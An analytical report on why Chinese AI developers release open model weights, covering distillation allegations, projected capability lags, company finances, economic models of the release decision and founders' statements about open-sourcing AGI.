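American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of closing the gap by distilling the outputs of American models. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party allege that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". According to their foreword, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. The committees add that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data, which is different from copying a model.

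DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that its web training data would include some AI-written text. Their answer concerns one early model and doesn't show what other companies did later. One outside observer, thezvi, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practice.

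If Chinese developers depended entirely on distillation, the lag could shrink but never disappear. An American company would first have to offer the stronger model, and the Chinese developer would then need time to collect outputs and train on them. American companies could also lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking the accounts used to collect outputs, which is partly why Ahmed expects it to grow.

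The test results do not fit such complete dependence. K3.1 Pro beat both American models on SWE-Marathon, though it might have combined lessons from several teachers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at writing exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such work, which leave a student little to copy. Yet GLM-5.3 learned to write exploits soon afterwards, even though Anthropic had let only selected defenders use Mythos Preview. Z.ai could have had some help from other American models, but it probably developed much of this ability through its own training. Programming and hacking suit that approach because a computer can check each attempt.

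Distillation is therefore probably only part of what shortens the lag. It may matter more for AI research than for programming, because checking whether a proposed experiment was a good idea can take days of computing, so a developer with few chips would gain a great deal from a stronger model's examples. If American companies kept their best research systems for internal use, Chinese developers would have no such examples to collect.

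### Projecting a date from the lag

A simple way to project when an open model will match a closed model's score is to add the measured lag to the date the closed model reached it. GPT-6 Astra had scored 68.1 on Terminal-Bench Science by 23 October 2026, when Moonshot published its comparison. With the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro, an open model would match that score on 26 December 2026. With Epoch AI's average of four months, the date would be 23 February 2027, and with CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would be 23 June 2027, about six months after the earliest projection.

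The December date looks too early, because an open model would have to follow K3.1 Pro within nine weeks and score 30 points higher. A jump of that size is possible, though. K3.1 Pro gained 54 points over K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in about three months, and Moonshot achieved this by training the same underlying model further. It would be better to base the projection on a lag measured on scientific work than on one from a general index.

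OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it met that goal and released the system publicly at once, the same arithmetic suggests an open model would match it between about May and November 2028. But the published lags are measured from a closed model's public release, so if OpenAI first used the system privately for six months, an open equivalent would arrive six months later. OpenAI's research might also accelerate in the meantime, so the same lag in months would represent a larger difference in capability.

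## Commercial and practical reasons for releasing weights

Z.ai spent about $317 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and let anyone download the resulting GLM-5.2 model for free. Releasing weights can help a company commercially by winning foreign users, impressing investors and recruits, bringing customers to a cloud business and attracting improvements from outside. A shortage of chips also reduces the revenue lost by giving a model away, since the developer could not have served every customer itself. The evidence is much better for some of these motives than for others, and their strength depends on how the company makes its money.

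### How a company earns from a free model

Most customers want a model's answers but don't want to run the model themselves. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* distinguishes the fixed cost of research and development from the cost of inference, which means running the model to answer requests. A company that downloads someone else's weights avoids the development cost, but every request still costs money to answer. A developer can therefore publish its weights and still sell access, competing with other hosts on price, speed and reliability.

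Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) suggests that a company can release its weights and still make money selling access to its models. API and coding subscriptions brought in 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue, up from 15.2% a year earlier. Between January and late August, its average API price roughly doubled, while the number of tokens processed rose more than fortyfold. The gross margin on this business, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from just below zero to 24.6%. Other companies could legally host GLM-5.2 too, so free weights had evidently not forced Z.ai to sell at cost.

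That margin is still far too small to pay for the research. Z.ai's gross profit from all its activities covered about 12% of its research spending, and MiniMax's covered 7%. A rival host does not have to fund that research, so it can survive on a margin that would ruin the developer. The developers' losses do not by themselves show that releasing weights is expensive, because a young closed developer that spent as heavily on research would probably lose money too.

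Z.ai used to depend on installing models on customers' premises. Mo and Chen (2026) report in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* that this was still its core business in 2025. Revenue from it fell by a fifth in the first half of 2026, and its gross margin fell from 59% to 38%. Z.ai attributes the decline to being more selective about projects and to customers moving to the API. Another possible cause is that a bank with competent engineers can now download a GLM model and install it without paying Z.ai. Z.ai's financial accounts are compatible with all three explanations.

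### Users who distrust Chinese hosts

A company in Frankfurt may like the price of a Chinese model but refuse to send its customers' records to a server in China. If the weights are public, the company can run the model itself or rent it from a cloud provider it already trusts. The developer earns nothing directly from this customer unless its licence requires the cloud provider to pay, as Moonshot's K3 licence can. But engineers learn to use the model and build software around it, and some of those users may later pay for a hosted service.

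MiniMax's foreign revenue is weaker evidence of this motive than it looks, because its foreign customers pay for MiniMax's own services and so do not object to a Chinese supplier. The company earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) put the international share at more than 70%. Over a third of its revenue also comes from consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI, for which the weights of a language model matter little.

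Marketing spending is perhaps more informative. MiniMax's selling expenses fell by 18% while its revenue nearly quadrupled, and Z.ai's fell by 15% while its revenue grew fivefold. MiniMax says it cut promotion because it was pursuing "organic" growth in users. A strong open release attracts press coverage and developers' attention that a company would otherwise have to buy. The figures fit the idea that free models serve as advertising, but they would look much the same if the models had simply improved.

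Z.ai has also won developers without offering them weights. Before it launched GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it put the model on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode under the name Ox-Alpha, without revealing who had made it. Users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. Anonymous previews like this are usually free, which must have helped, but many developers will evidently use a good model that they cannot download. The case for open weights as a way to win users therefore rests mainly on cautious businesses that would never send their data to an unknown company.

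### Investors and recruits

Webster thinks other Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 how much an open release could help them attract investment and talent. Moonshot's fundraising appears to support this. ChinaTechNews reported in *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) that the company raised $3.5 billion in July 2026, after originally seeking $1 billion to $2 billion. (The title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars; it was US$35 billion.) The round closed within two days of the release of Kimi K3's weights.

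The timing is limited evidence that releasing the weights helped Moonshot attract investors. The same outlet's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) had already put the likely valuation above $30 billion a week before the weights came out, so investors had formed most of their opinion while K3 was available only from Moonshot. They knew the weights were coming, and they may have valued the following that Moonshot's earlier open models had won. But K3's results alone could explain their enthusiasm, and Moonshot might have raised as much with a closed model that had the same results.

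The effect of openness on recruitment is even harder to assess. Researchers who work on an open model can show it to anyone, and other specialists can examine what they did, while much of the work at a closed laboratory stays secret. This should matter to small companies, where a few good hires can make a large difference. MiniMax had 568 full-time employees in June and Z.ai had 981. Neither gives figures that would separate the appeal of openness from that of high pay, shares in a fast-growing company or interesting work.

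### Selling cloud computing around the model

Alibaba can profit from a free model by renting out the computers that run it. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in March 2026 that stronger models make its other cloud offerings more attractive to customers, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips. It had shipped 470,000 by February, and more than 60% of them served outside customers through its cloud. Few customers own hardware that can run a model as large as Qwen3.8-Max. In August 2026, the month it published that model, Alibaba began renting out machines large enough to run one of that size.

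Some of the benefit goes to competitors, because anyone can run Qwen on another company's cloud, but a large market share reduces this loss. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba holds 38.1% of China's AI cloud market, so new demand for Qwen within China has a good chance of reaching its own data centres.

In the following quarter, July to September, Alibaba's cloud revenue reached RMB61 billion (about $9 billion), 53% more than a year earlier, and AI products supplied 29% of it (Rao, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Growth had been 45% in the previous quarter, before Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. But growth was already accelerating while the Max models were closed, so the release may not explain the increase. The new demand came from AI laboratories, carmakers, banks and biotechnology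 companies, and Alibaba does not disclose how many of them use Qwen. Wu's remark to investors was about strong models, and a strong closed model offered only on Alibaba's cloud might attract customers just as well.

Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the releases serve a larger commercial strategy abroad, similar to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. In her account, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the surrounding hardware and services, and end up with customers who depend on them. The analogy is plausible for a country that buys its data centres, chips and cloud services from Chinese suppliers along with the model, but weaker elsewhere. A telephone operator cannot easily replace its base stations, whereas a business that runs Qwen on an American cloud has bought nothing from Alibaba and can usually switch to another model with moderate testing and rewriting.

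### Improvements from outside

Developers also hope that people who use an open model will improve it. Outsiders find faults, adapt the model to new chips and write software that runs it more cheaply. Z.ai built the system that serves GLM-5.3-Flash on top of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, so it got much of the basic engineering for free. The model also connects its layers with a method from a paper by researchers at DeepSeek, a competitor, but DeepSeek could have published that paper while keeping its weights private.

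Z.ai tells its shareholders that the wide distribution open source brings is a prerequisite for getting feedback from real tasks. It trains new models partly on records of long tasks gathered through developers and industry partners. This feedback is valuable because records of where a model failed in real work are scarce. But a company that runs GLM privately sends none of it back. The useful records come mainly from Z.ai's own API and coding tools, so open weights help only indirectly, by bringing in developers who later use those services. Alibaba describes collecting much the same feedback through its Qwen app, which does not require it to release weights.

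### Too few chips to serve everyone

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. A chip running a model for customers cannot train the next model at the same time, and Webster lists this conflict among the reasons to publish weights. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve users on their own hardware, and foreign hosts can use chips that the developer could not import.

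Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve 100 customers, but 150 want its model. If it keeps the model closed, 50 of them go without or choose a competitor. If it publishes the weights, those 50 can use the model elsewhere, and the developer loses no sales to them because it could not have served them. It does risk losing some of the original 100 to a cheaper host. Scarcity therefore explains why a release costs the developer little, but the benefit has to come from something else, such as publicity or a licence fee.

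The shortage affects even the largest companies. Rao reports Wu's warning that new controls on computing hardware would affect Alibaba's products in 2027, when Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45%. Rao also reports that Alibaba may reduce its long-term plans for building capacity. Z.ai has doubled its prices, as one would expect of a company with more demand than it can meet. Outside hosts offered K3 as soon as its weights came out, which must have reduced the load on Moonshot's own servers.

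Two facts are evidence against chip scarcity as the main motive. Moonshot withheld the weights of K3.1 Pro for about twelve days after launch, when curiosity about a new model is greatest. A company mainly trying to reduce demand on its own servers would have released them immediately. Z.ai has eased the shortage in another way, and says it now runs inference on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and that its cost per token fell by 80% in the first half of the year. As Chinese chips improve, developers will be able to serve more paying customers themselves and will give up more revenue by releasing weights.

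### Who can afford to keep releasing

The companies with published accounts or reported revenue vary widely in size. The table converts amounts in renminbi to dollars. Alibaba's profits and losses exclude interest, tax and some other costs, so they are only roughly comparable with the net losses of the two listed start-ups.

| Business | Period | Revenue | Main sources | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
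| Alibaba, cloud and chips | Jul–Sept 2026 | $9.0 billion | Cloud computing | $1.3 billion profit |
| Alibaba, AI labs and applications | Jul–Sept 2026 | $0.65 billion | Models, Qwen app, office software | $1.5 billion loss |
| Z.ai | Jan–Jun 2026 | $142 million | API and subscriptions 86.5%, on-site deployment 13.5% | $308 million loss |
| MiniMax | Jan–Jun 2026 | $117 million | API and enterprise services 63%, consumer products 37% | $358 million loss |
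| Moonshot | June 2026 | $300 million a year at the current rate | – | – |

Alibaba can most easily absorb the cost of releasing weights. Its shopping businesses earned nearly three times as much between April and June 2026 as its AI laboratories and applications lost, and its cloud division earns money whether customers run Qwen or a competitor's model. But the group invested more than RMB118 billion in data centres and chips over two quarters, and spent more cash than it took in during both. Wu does not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. If shareholders lose patience before then, Alibaba could go back to selling its Max models only through its cloud, as it did until August 2026. ByteDance and Baidu have kept flagship models closed even though they also sell cloud computing, so a cloud business can help a company afford to release weights without obliging it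 to.

DeepSeek publishes no accounts. For years, profits from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, paid for its research, so its releases did not have to earn anything. That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek first took outside money. It raised more than RMB50 billion (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed a controlling share himself, and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October.

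*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) notes that Liang repeatedly told these investors in May that he was pursuing artificial general intelligence. Because Liang has control and DeepSeek has so much money, the company is under less commercial pressure to close its models than any of the start-ups. It also has less commercial need to keep them open, since it no longer has to attract attention to raise funds. Its release policy depends mostly on what Liang wants and what officials allow.

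Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's October funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Their shares may give them earlier knowledge of the company's plans. But the government could already block a release without owning a stake, so the investment is only weak evidence that it intends to block one.

Start-ups that depend on their models for income are under the most financial pressure. Z.ai had about $594 million in cash at the end of June, enough for roughly another year at its recent rate of loss unless it borrows or sells more shares. MiniMax had $1.3 billion, enough for a little under two years. Both went public in January. MiniMax's founders hold shares with extra votes, so outside investors cannot easily overrule them but can refuse to provide more money. Z.ai assures its investors that "open-source and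 safety are not cost items", which suggests that some of them had wondered about the expense.

Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong and will soon face the same questions. Investors valued it at $35 billion, well over a hundred times its annual revenue, which makes sense only if sales grow enormously. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was already preparing a further round at up to $50 billion, even though open-weight AI loses money.

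Withholding weights would not necessarily help these companies. A start-up that did so would be selling a model somewhat weaker than the best American ones while competing with free Chinese models of similar quality. It would also lose the publicity that has kept its marketing costs down. So far, the start-ups have looked for revenue in smaller ways. Moonshot asks large hosts for a commercial agreement and gives itself a head start on sales, and Z.ai has raised its prices. The start-ups keep releasing weights partly because of competition, and they might stop if several rivals did so at once.

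A developer can also use its model internally, and sales don't measure the value of that use. Z.ai reports that an agent running on GLM-5.3 halved the time its engineers needed to write the low-level routines that make a model run efficiently on Chinese chips. Chinese developers have published few measurements of this kind. If such gains spread to the rest of Z.ai's research, GLM could become worth more to the company as a private tool than as a product, even while API sales were still growing.

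## How the incentive to release changes as models speed up research

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets its rivals use the same tool it uses itself. If the model is mainly a product, the developer mainly loses sales, but if the model also speeds up AI research, the developer gives up a head start on the next model as well, which can be a far larger loss. In theory, release makes most sense for a developer that is behind its competitors or has too little computing power to exploit a lead. Existing analyses each cover only part of the decision, and most leave out research automation.

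### Bostrom on openness and the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), examines whether promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas would be good for the world. Much of his argument also applies to weights. He expects such openness to make the race to advanced AI closer, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. The leader would then find it hard to pause, since a less careful rival could overtake it during, say, six months of extra safety work.

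A calculation in Bostrom's notes shows why small developers benefit when others publish. Suppose an advanced system requires *k* ideas, and a laboratory has probability *p* of finding each one in the time available. If it must find them all itself, its chance of success is *p* to the power *k*. Suppose the system requires five ideas, and *p* is 0.5 for a small laboratory and 0.9 for one about three times as large (both values are invented). The small laboratory then succeeds 3% of the time and the large one 59%. If others have already published four of the ideas, the chances rise to 50% and 90%. Bostrom calls the calculation too simple to be realistic. Even in the calculation, the small laboratory gains from publishing its own work only if others publish in return, as Chinese developers to some extent do.

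Bostrom sets aside the private benefits of openness, such as recruitment and prestige, so he does not explain why a company would choose it. He points out that a project can start open and close later. Its early publications do it little harm, because most of their contents would have spread anyway by the time advanced AI arrives. But openness that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. A Chinese company could benefit from openness for years and stop just before its models began doing most of its research.

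### Why a developer that is behind would publish

In 2001, IBM gave away code worth $40 million from VisualAge, a programming tool that was losing to Microsoft's Visual Studio. Outside programmers improved the resulting product, Eclipse, and IBM sold additional tools for it. *Software Innovation and the Open Source threat* (Lambardi, 2009) uses this case to motivate an economic model of two competing firms. A firm that opens its basic product can no longer charge for it, but it can still sell extras, and its users do some of the development for free. In the model, the weaker firm switches to open source once it falls far enough behind, and the leader may slow its own innovation to avoid provoking the switch. Free development help is probably worth less in AI, because outsiders can adapt a large model but few can afford to train its successor.

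*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) applies game theory to AI, assuming a winner-takes-all race in which each developer cares about its own progress minus that of its best rival. Publishing is worthwhile if the developer gains more from the outside community than its best rival gains from the release. Suppose, with invented scores, that three developers stand at 100, 80 and 70. If the last one publishes, it gains 3 points, the second gains 15, and the leader gains 1 because it already has something better. The last developer's gap to the leader shrinks from 30 points to 28, so publishing is worthwhile. If the leader published instead, and gained 3 points while the second developer gained 15, its lead would fall from 20 points to 8.

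In this game the last developer loses nothing by helping the second, which is unrealistic for Chinese start-ups that compete for the same customers and investors. The game also leaves out revenue and treats each gain as a fixed amount, so being ahead never helps a developer get further ahead.

A developer that expects to lose may also publish to reduce what the winner gets. *Publish or Perish*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that a firm about to lose a patent race can do better by publishing its findings, which may stop its rival from obtaining the patent. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, add that disclosure can prolong the race, because an invention must then be better to qualify for a patent. A free model similarly limits what a closed developer can earn from sales, since customers will pay only for the closed model's extra quality.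 But the closed developer can still use its better model for research, so publishing does much less to reduce the winner's gain if that gain is mainly faster research.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) studies a company whose model is better than any open one. Releasing the model means giving up API revenue, but outsiders then help improve it. In Habibi's theory, the company releases the model if its lead over the best open alternative is below a threshold, and otherwise keeps it closed. In data on 86 models, a lead of ten more points on a general-knowledge test went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. This is only a correlation, and the paper dates from January 2025, when Chinese open models were only beginning to attract wide attention abroad. Still, the theory fits the Chinese start-ups fairly well. They may trail the American companies by months, but the threshold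 applies to their lead over other open models, and they overtake one another so often that none keeps a large lead.

Leaders do not always gain by closing, however. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a developer whose business customer might later switch to a new competitor. Openness makes it easier for the customer to adapt the developer's model, but also easier to move to another one. If the customer learns little specific to the model, the developer opens fully and charges a high fee before the customer can switch. If the customer learns somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If the customer learns a great deal, it will probably stay anyway, so the developer can be more open again. Xu and colleagues hold model quality fixed, so their developer has no research lead to protect.

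### A rule for the decision

These analyses suggest a simple rule. A developer should release a model if the gains from adoption and recruitment exceed the lost hosting revenue plus the value of the head start given up:

*Net gain from release = adoption and recruitment gains − lost hosting revenue − head start given up*

An open model can bring its developer reputation, investment and outside improvements. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that, other things being equal, a closed model brings in more hosting revenue in the short run, meaning revenue from running the model for customers. Keeping the model to itself would also give the developer a head start in building later models.

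The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Adoption and recruitment gains | Lost hosting revenue | Head start given up | Net gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model only assists researchers | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| The model greatly speeds up research | 10 | 4 | 10 | −4 |
| The model greatly speeds up research, but the developer can use only half of the head start | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

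If a developer gains 10 from releasing a model and loses 4 in hosting revenue, it releases as long as the head start it gives up is worth less than 6. Companies' accounts give some idea of hosting revenue, but nobody has published a good estimate of the gains from release or the value of the head start for any Chinese developer.

### Why the head start becomes more valuable

If better models speed up research, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in ability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories. They start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, a given amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The whole period takes 18 months in Gan's main example, but the second half of the progress takes only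 about three. A rival three months behind would therefore have made only about half the progress when the leader finished. Gan's equations imply that a three-month lead at the start is equivalent to about 4% of the total progress.

Gan also puts a value on arriving early. Three laboratories that arrive together each have a one in three chance of winning the commercial prize. A laboratory that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance, and by the same formula a four-month lead gives about 40%. Gan set the value of a lead so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research, and did not estimate it from data.

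If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, though delaying publication would restore part of the head start. Gan assumes that laboratories publish and does not explain why they would. By a rough estimate from the formula, a twelve-day lead, about as long as Moonshot held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would raise a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 34%. A developer that wanted to publish and still protect a research lead would have to wait months, by which time the model might attract much less attention.

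How long a head start lasts also depends on how quickly rivals could catch up without the release. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag (the time since the leader was at the follower's present level) from catch-up time (how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead). A follower with plenty of computing power might close a six-month lag in two months, so secrecy would protect the leader for only two months. In this analysis, the follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it loses the second source if it takes the lead. A Chinese developer that overtook the American companies would therefore learn less from others and give away more by releasing its models.

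### What scarce computing power changes

Release still benefits the developer in the last row of the table because a model that can do research is of little use to a company without enough chips to run it or to carry out the experiments it proposes. Such a developer would gain little by keeping its best model secret, while releasing it would bring users and recruits straight away.

The shortage might have to be severe, though. In Gan's equations, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so a laboratory would have to lose three-quarters of its computing power to halve its pace of research. Halving the computing power devoted to research delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.1 months, partly because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing. If experiments need more computing power than Gan assumes, chip controls would do more to preserve the case for release.

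Scarce computing power can also make release more dangerous to the developer. Suppose the developer could use only half of its head start, but a foreign competitor with more chips could use all of it. By publishing, the developer would give up something worth 5 to itself and hand its competitor something worth 10. A company interested only in its own sales might not mind, but one that wanted to be first would mind a great deal, because it would count the competitor's gain as its own loss, as in the game described by Mladenovic and colleagues. Scarce computing power therefore preserves the case for release most clearly if the best-equipped competitors already have something as good. A government might also weigh a foreign competitor's gain more heavily than the company does.

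### Where the rule could mislead

The value of a head start depends on what rivals already have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of who benefits from open-weight releases, cites the argument by Kapoor and colleagues that the risk of an open model should be measured against its substitutes. If every important rival has an equal model, the head start is worth nothing, and in the example release gains 6 however good the model is at research. A Chinese developer that only caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have little reason to withhold its model from them, but it would have some reason to withhold it from companies still behind, including its Chinese competitors. The case for release weakens as a developer catches up, and weakens most sharply if it moves ahead of everyone.

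The table also keeps the gains from release at 10 while the model improves, which may be wrong. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), an open developer gives up direct revenue for a gain in reputation that grows in proportion to the model's performance. If the gains rose from 10 to 15, release would still have a net gain of 1 even with a head start worth 10. A better model would probably also earn more in hosting fees, so the net effect is unclear. Research automation seems likely to raise the value of secrecy faster than the value of publicity, because a research lead can build on itself, but none of these analyses proves it.

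Some people would release a model from conviction, even at a loss. If a founder valued openness for its own sake at 5, the loss of 4 in the second row would become a gain of 1. A founder can also keep a model secret from conviction, for example because they think it is too dangerous to share. Conviction matters most in a company whose founder has firm control and does not need the money.

Finally, each developer's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two Chinese companies have equally good research models, and each would lose 4 overall by being the only one to publish. If one publishes anyway, the other no longer has a head start to protect, and customers who want a free model already have one. The second company's gains from publishing might fall from 10 to 5 and its lost revenue from 4 to 2, so it would now be 3 better off if it published too. The two companies could therefore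 settle into either keeping everything secret or publishing everything.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *how do open ai models affect incentive to race* suggests that open models probably reduce the profit motive for racing but can strengthen strategic motives such as national security. If so, a release could persuade commercial rivals to stop keeping their models private while making governments more eager to have a secret one. A single Chinese developer determined to publish could keep the country's other developers releasing too, as long as its models were as good as theirs.

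## What Chinese AI leaders have said about open-sourcing AGI

No leader of a Chinese AI company appears to have publicly promised to release the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, came closest in May 2026, when he reportedly told investors that the company's strongest model would probably be open. Other leaders have praised openness as a general value or made promises about particular products. Companies have mostly kept product promises that came with a date, but their broad declarations for or against openness have been a poor guide to what they did within a year or two.

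### What Liang Wenfeng has promised

In July 2024 an interviewer from the Chinese business publication Waves noted that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models and asked Liang whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He gave no conditions or time limit, and he said in the same interview that DeepSeek's ultimate goal was AGI. But the question was about company policy in general, and the interviewer did not ask whether the policy would cover AGI itself.

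Liang argued that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, whose members learn from every project. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect, which helps attract researchers. This is a good argument for releasing a model that depends on people to improve it, but a weaker one for releasing a model that can do research itself, because a competitor who downloads such a model gets some of the skill Liang expected to stay with his staff.

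Liang reportedly went further at an online meeting with investors, which OODA Loop dates to 20 May 2026. A transcript of nearly four hours of remarks began to circulate in July, but The Low Down, which translated part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) offers some earlier corroboration. It reported on 22 May that he had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. That could mean publishing the research that leads towards AGI without necessarily releasing AGI itself.

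English translations differ on how firmly Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek would open-source its strongest model. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model "may also be open-sourced". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, reports that the company is "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. The Chinese word is *keneng*, which can mean either. "Likely" seems the better reading, because Liang added that he could see no benefit in closed models and that DeepSeek's vision required openness. Still, he hedged only about the strongest model, just after saying more firmly that DeepSeek would release models.

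Liang also gave the investors a financial argument. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new servers pay for themselves in about ten months, which he described as roughly a sixfold profit. At those prices, he said, outside hosts cannot undercut DeepSeek even with the same weights, because they run the model less efficiently. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, a host that charged twenty times its costs could take its customers. His claim that openness does not hurt the business therefore depends on modest prices, and it does not address whether releasing the weights would give up a head start in research.

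Liang put DeepSeek one to two years behind the Americans, with a twentieth of their computing power, and hoped to cut the lag to between three and six months. He thought it unrealistic to overtake them across the board while the difference in computing power remained so large. Because he expected DeepSeek to stay behind, his intention to publish its strongest model is weak evidence of what the company would do if it took the lead.

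### Alibaba's statements about superintelligence

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, has linked openness to superintelligence more directly than Liang. In his keynote at Alibaba's Apsara conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, he called AGI a near certainty and predicted an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that "can self-iterate and evolve" (ChinaTalk, *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*). He expected this system to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers" (Geopolitechs, *Alibaba CEO*). He also said that open models would create far more value than closed ones in the ASI era, and that Alibaba would "firmly choose open source" (GMT8 Press, *Wu Yongming*, 2025).

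Eddie Wu's statement combined a forecast about the ASI era with a description of Alibaba's current strategy. He did not say that Alibaba would publish a superintelligent model. He presented openness as a way to support developers, and he wanted Qwen to become the "Android system of the AI era". Alibaba could fit that comparison and still keep much of its technology secret, since Google publishes Android's core code but not its app store, maps or search. Alibaba was doing something similar at the time, when it launched Qwen3-Max as a closed model that same month.

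Two Alibaba executives have also spoken about open-sourcing the company's current products, but neither's claims extend to AGI. Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said in July 2025 that the Qwen family had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing" (China Daily, *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025). Ye presumably meant that Alibaba offered open models of every size and for every kind of input, because its Max models were still closed. Joe Tsai, the group's chairman, has argued in public talks that free models spread faster and that Alibaba makes its money from the computing they need.

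### Founders who changed their minds

In an early 2024 interview with Tencent News, Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin said it would probably make no sense for a company with a leading model to open-source it. He thought companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so, to disrupt the market. Moonshot was selling a closed chatbot at the time. In July 2025, after DeepSeek's success, it released the open-weight model Kimi K2 and became one of the most consistent publishers of large models.

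Yang's 2024 view is compatible with Moonshot's later open releases. He expected companies that were behind to publish their models, and Moonshot trails the best American companies. If he still holds that view, he would want to stop once Moonshot had a model clearly ahead of the rest. He may have changed his mind, but his 2024 remark is the clearest sign from any of these founders that success could lead a company to stop releasing its models openly.

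Yan Junjie of MiniMax also came to favour open releases, and more enthusiastically. He told the business outlet LatePost in January 2025 that, if he could choose again, he would have released models openly from the first day. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, he said that AGI should belong to the companies that build it and to their many users, not to a single organisation. The July statement is explicitly about AGI, but a company could claim to honour it by selling cheap access to a closed model.

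Zhipu (now Z.ai), led by chief executive Zhang Peng, declared 2025 its "open-source year" and has continued to publish open models since the year ended. Its founding scientist, Tang Jie, convened the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. He warned there that China's open releases had made some people think it had caught up with America, when the gap might be widening because the best American models were closed.

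### Self-improving AI and its dangers

Liang told the investors that the next big step was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience as an employee does. After that, he expected models to develop their own next versions. When asked what he wanted from AGI, he said that it should build the next model. By this definition, promising to release AGI would mean promising to release a system that runs the whole research cycle, an implication he does not seem to have fully noticed.

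He also said that DeepSeek already judged its models partly by how much they helped its own researchers. In The Low Down's translation, he said the first goal is for a model to be useful to DeepSeek itself, since that brings the next version sooner. He added that AI could not yet work on its own but was already very useful alongside people. He still did not reconsider openness, and he offered to help competitors, naming Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, because he said DeepSeek loses nothing by it. One possible reason he did not reconsider is that he expects self-improvement to arrive gradually. If there is no obvious moment when a model becomes able to replace researchers, a company can keep following its old release policy without ever deciding to apply it to AGI.

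ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes that Liang implicitly assumes future systems, including AGI, will be open. That seems a fair reading, but he could abandon an assumption more easily than a promise. The article also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, so Liang has not explained how he would respond if his staff or the government told him a model was too dangerous to publish.

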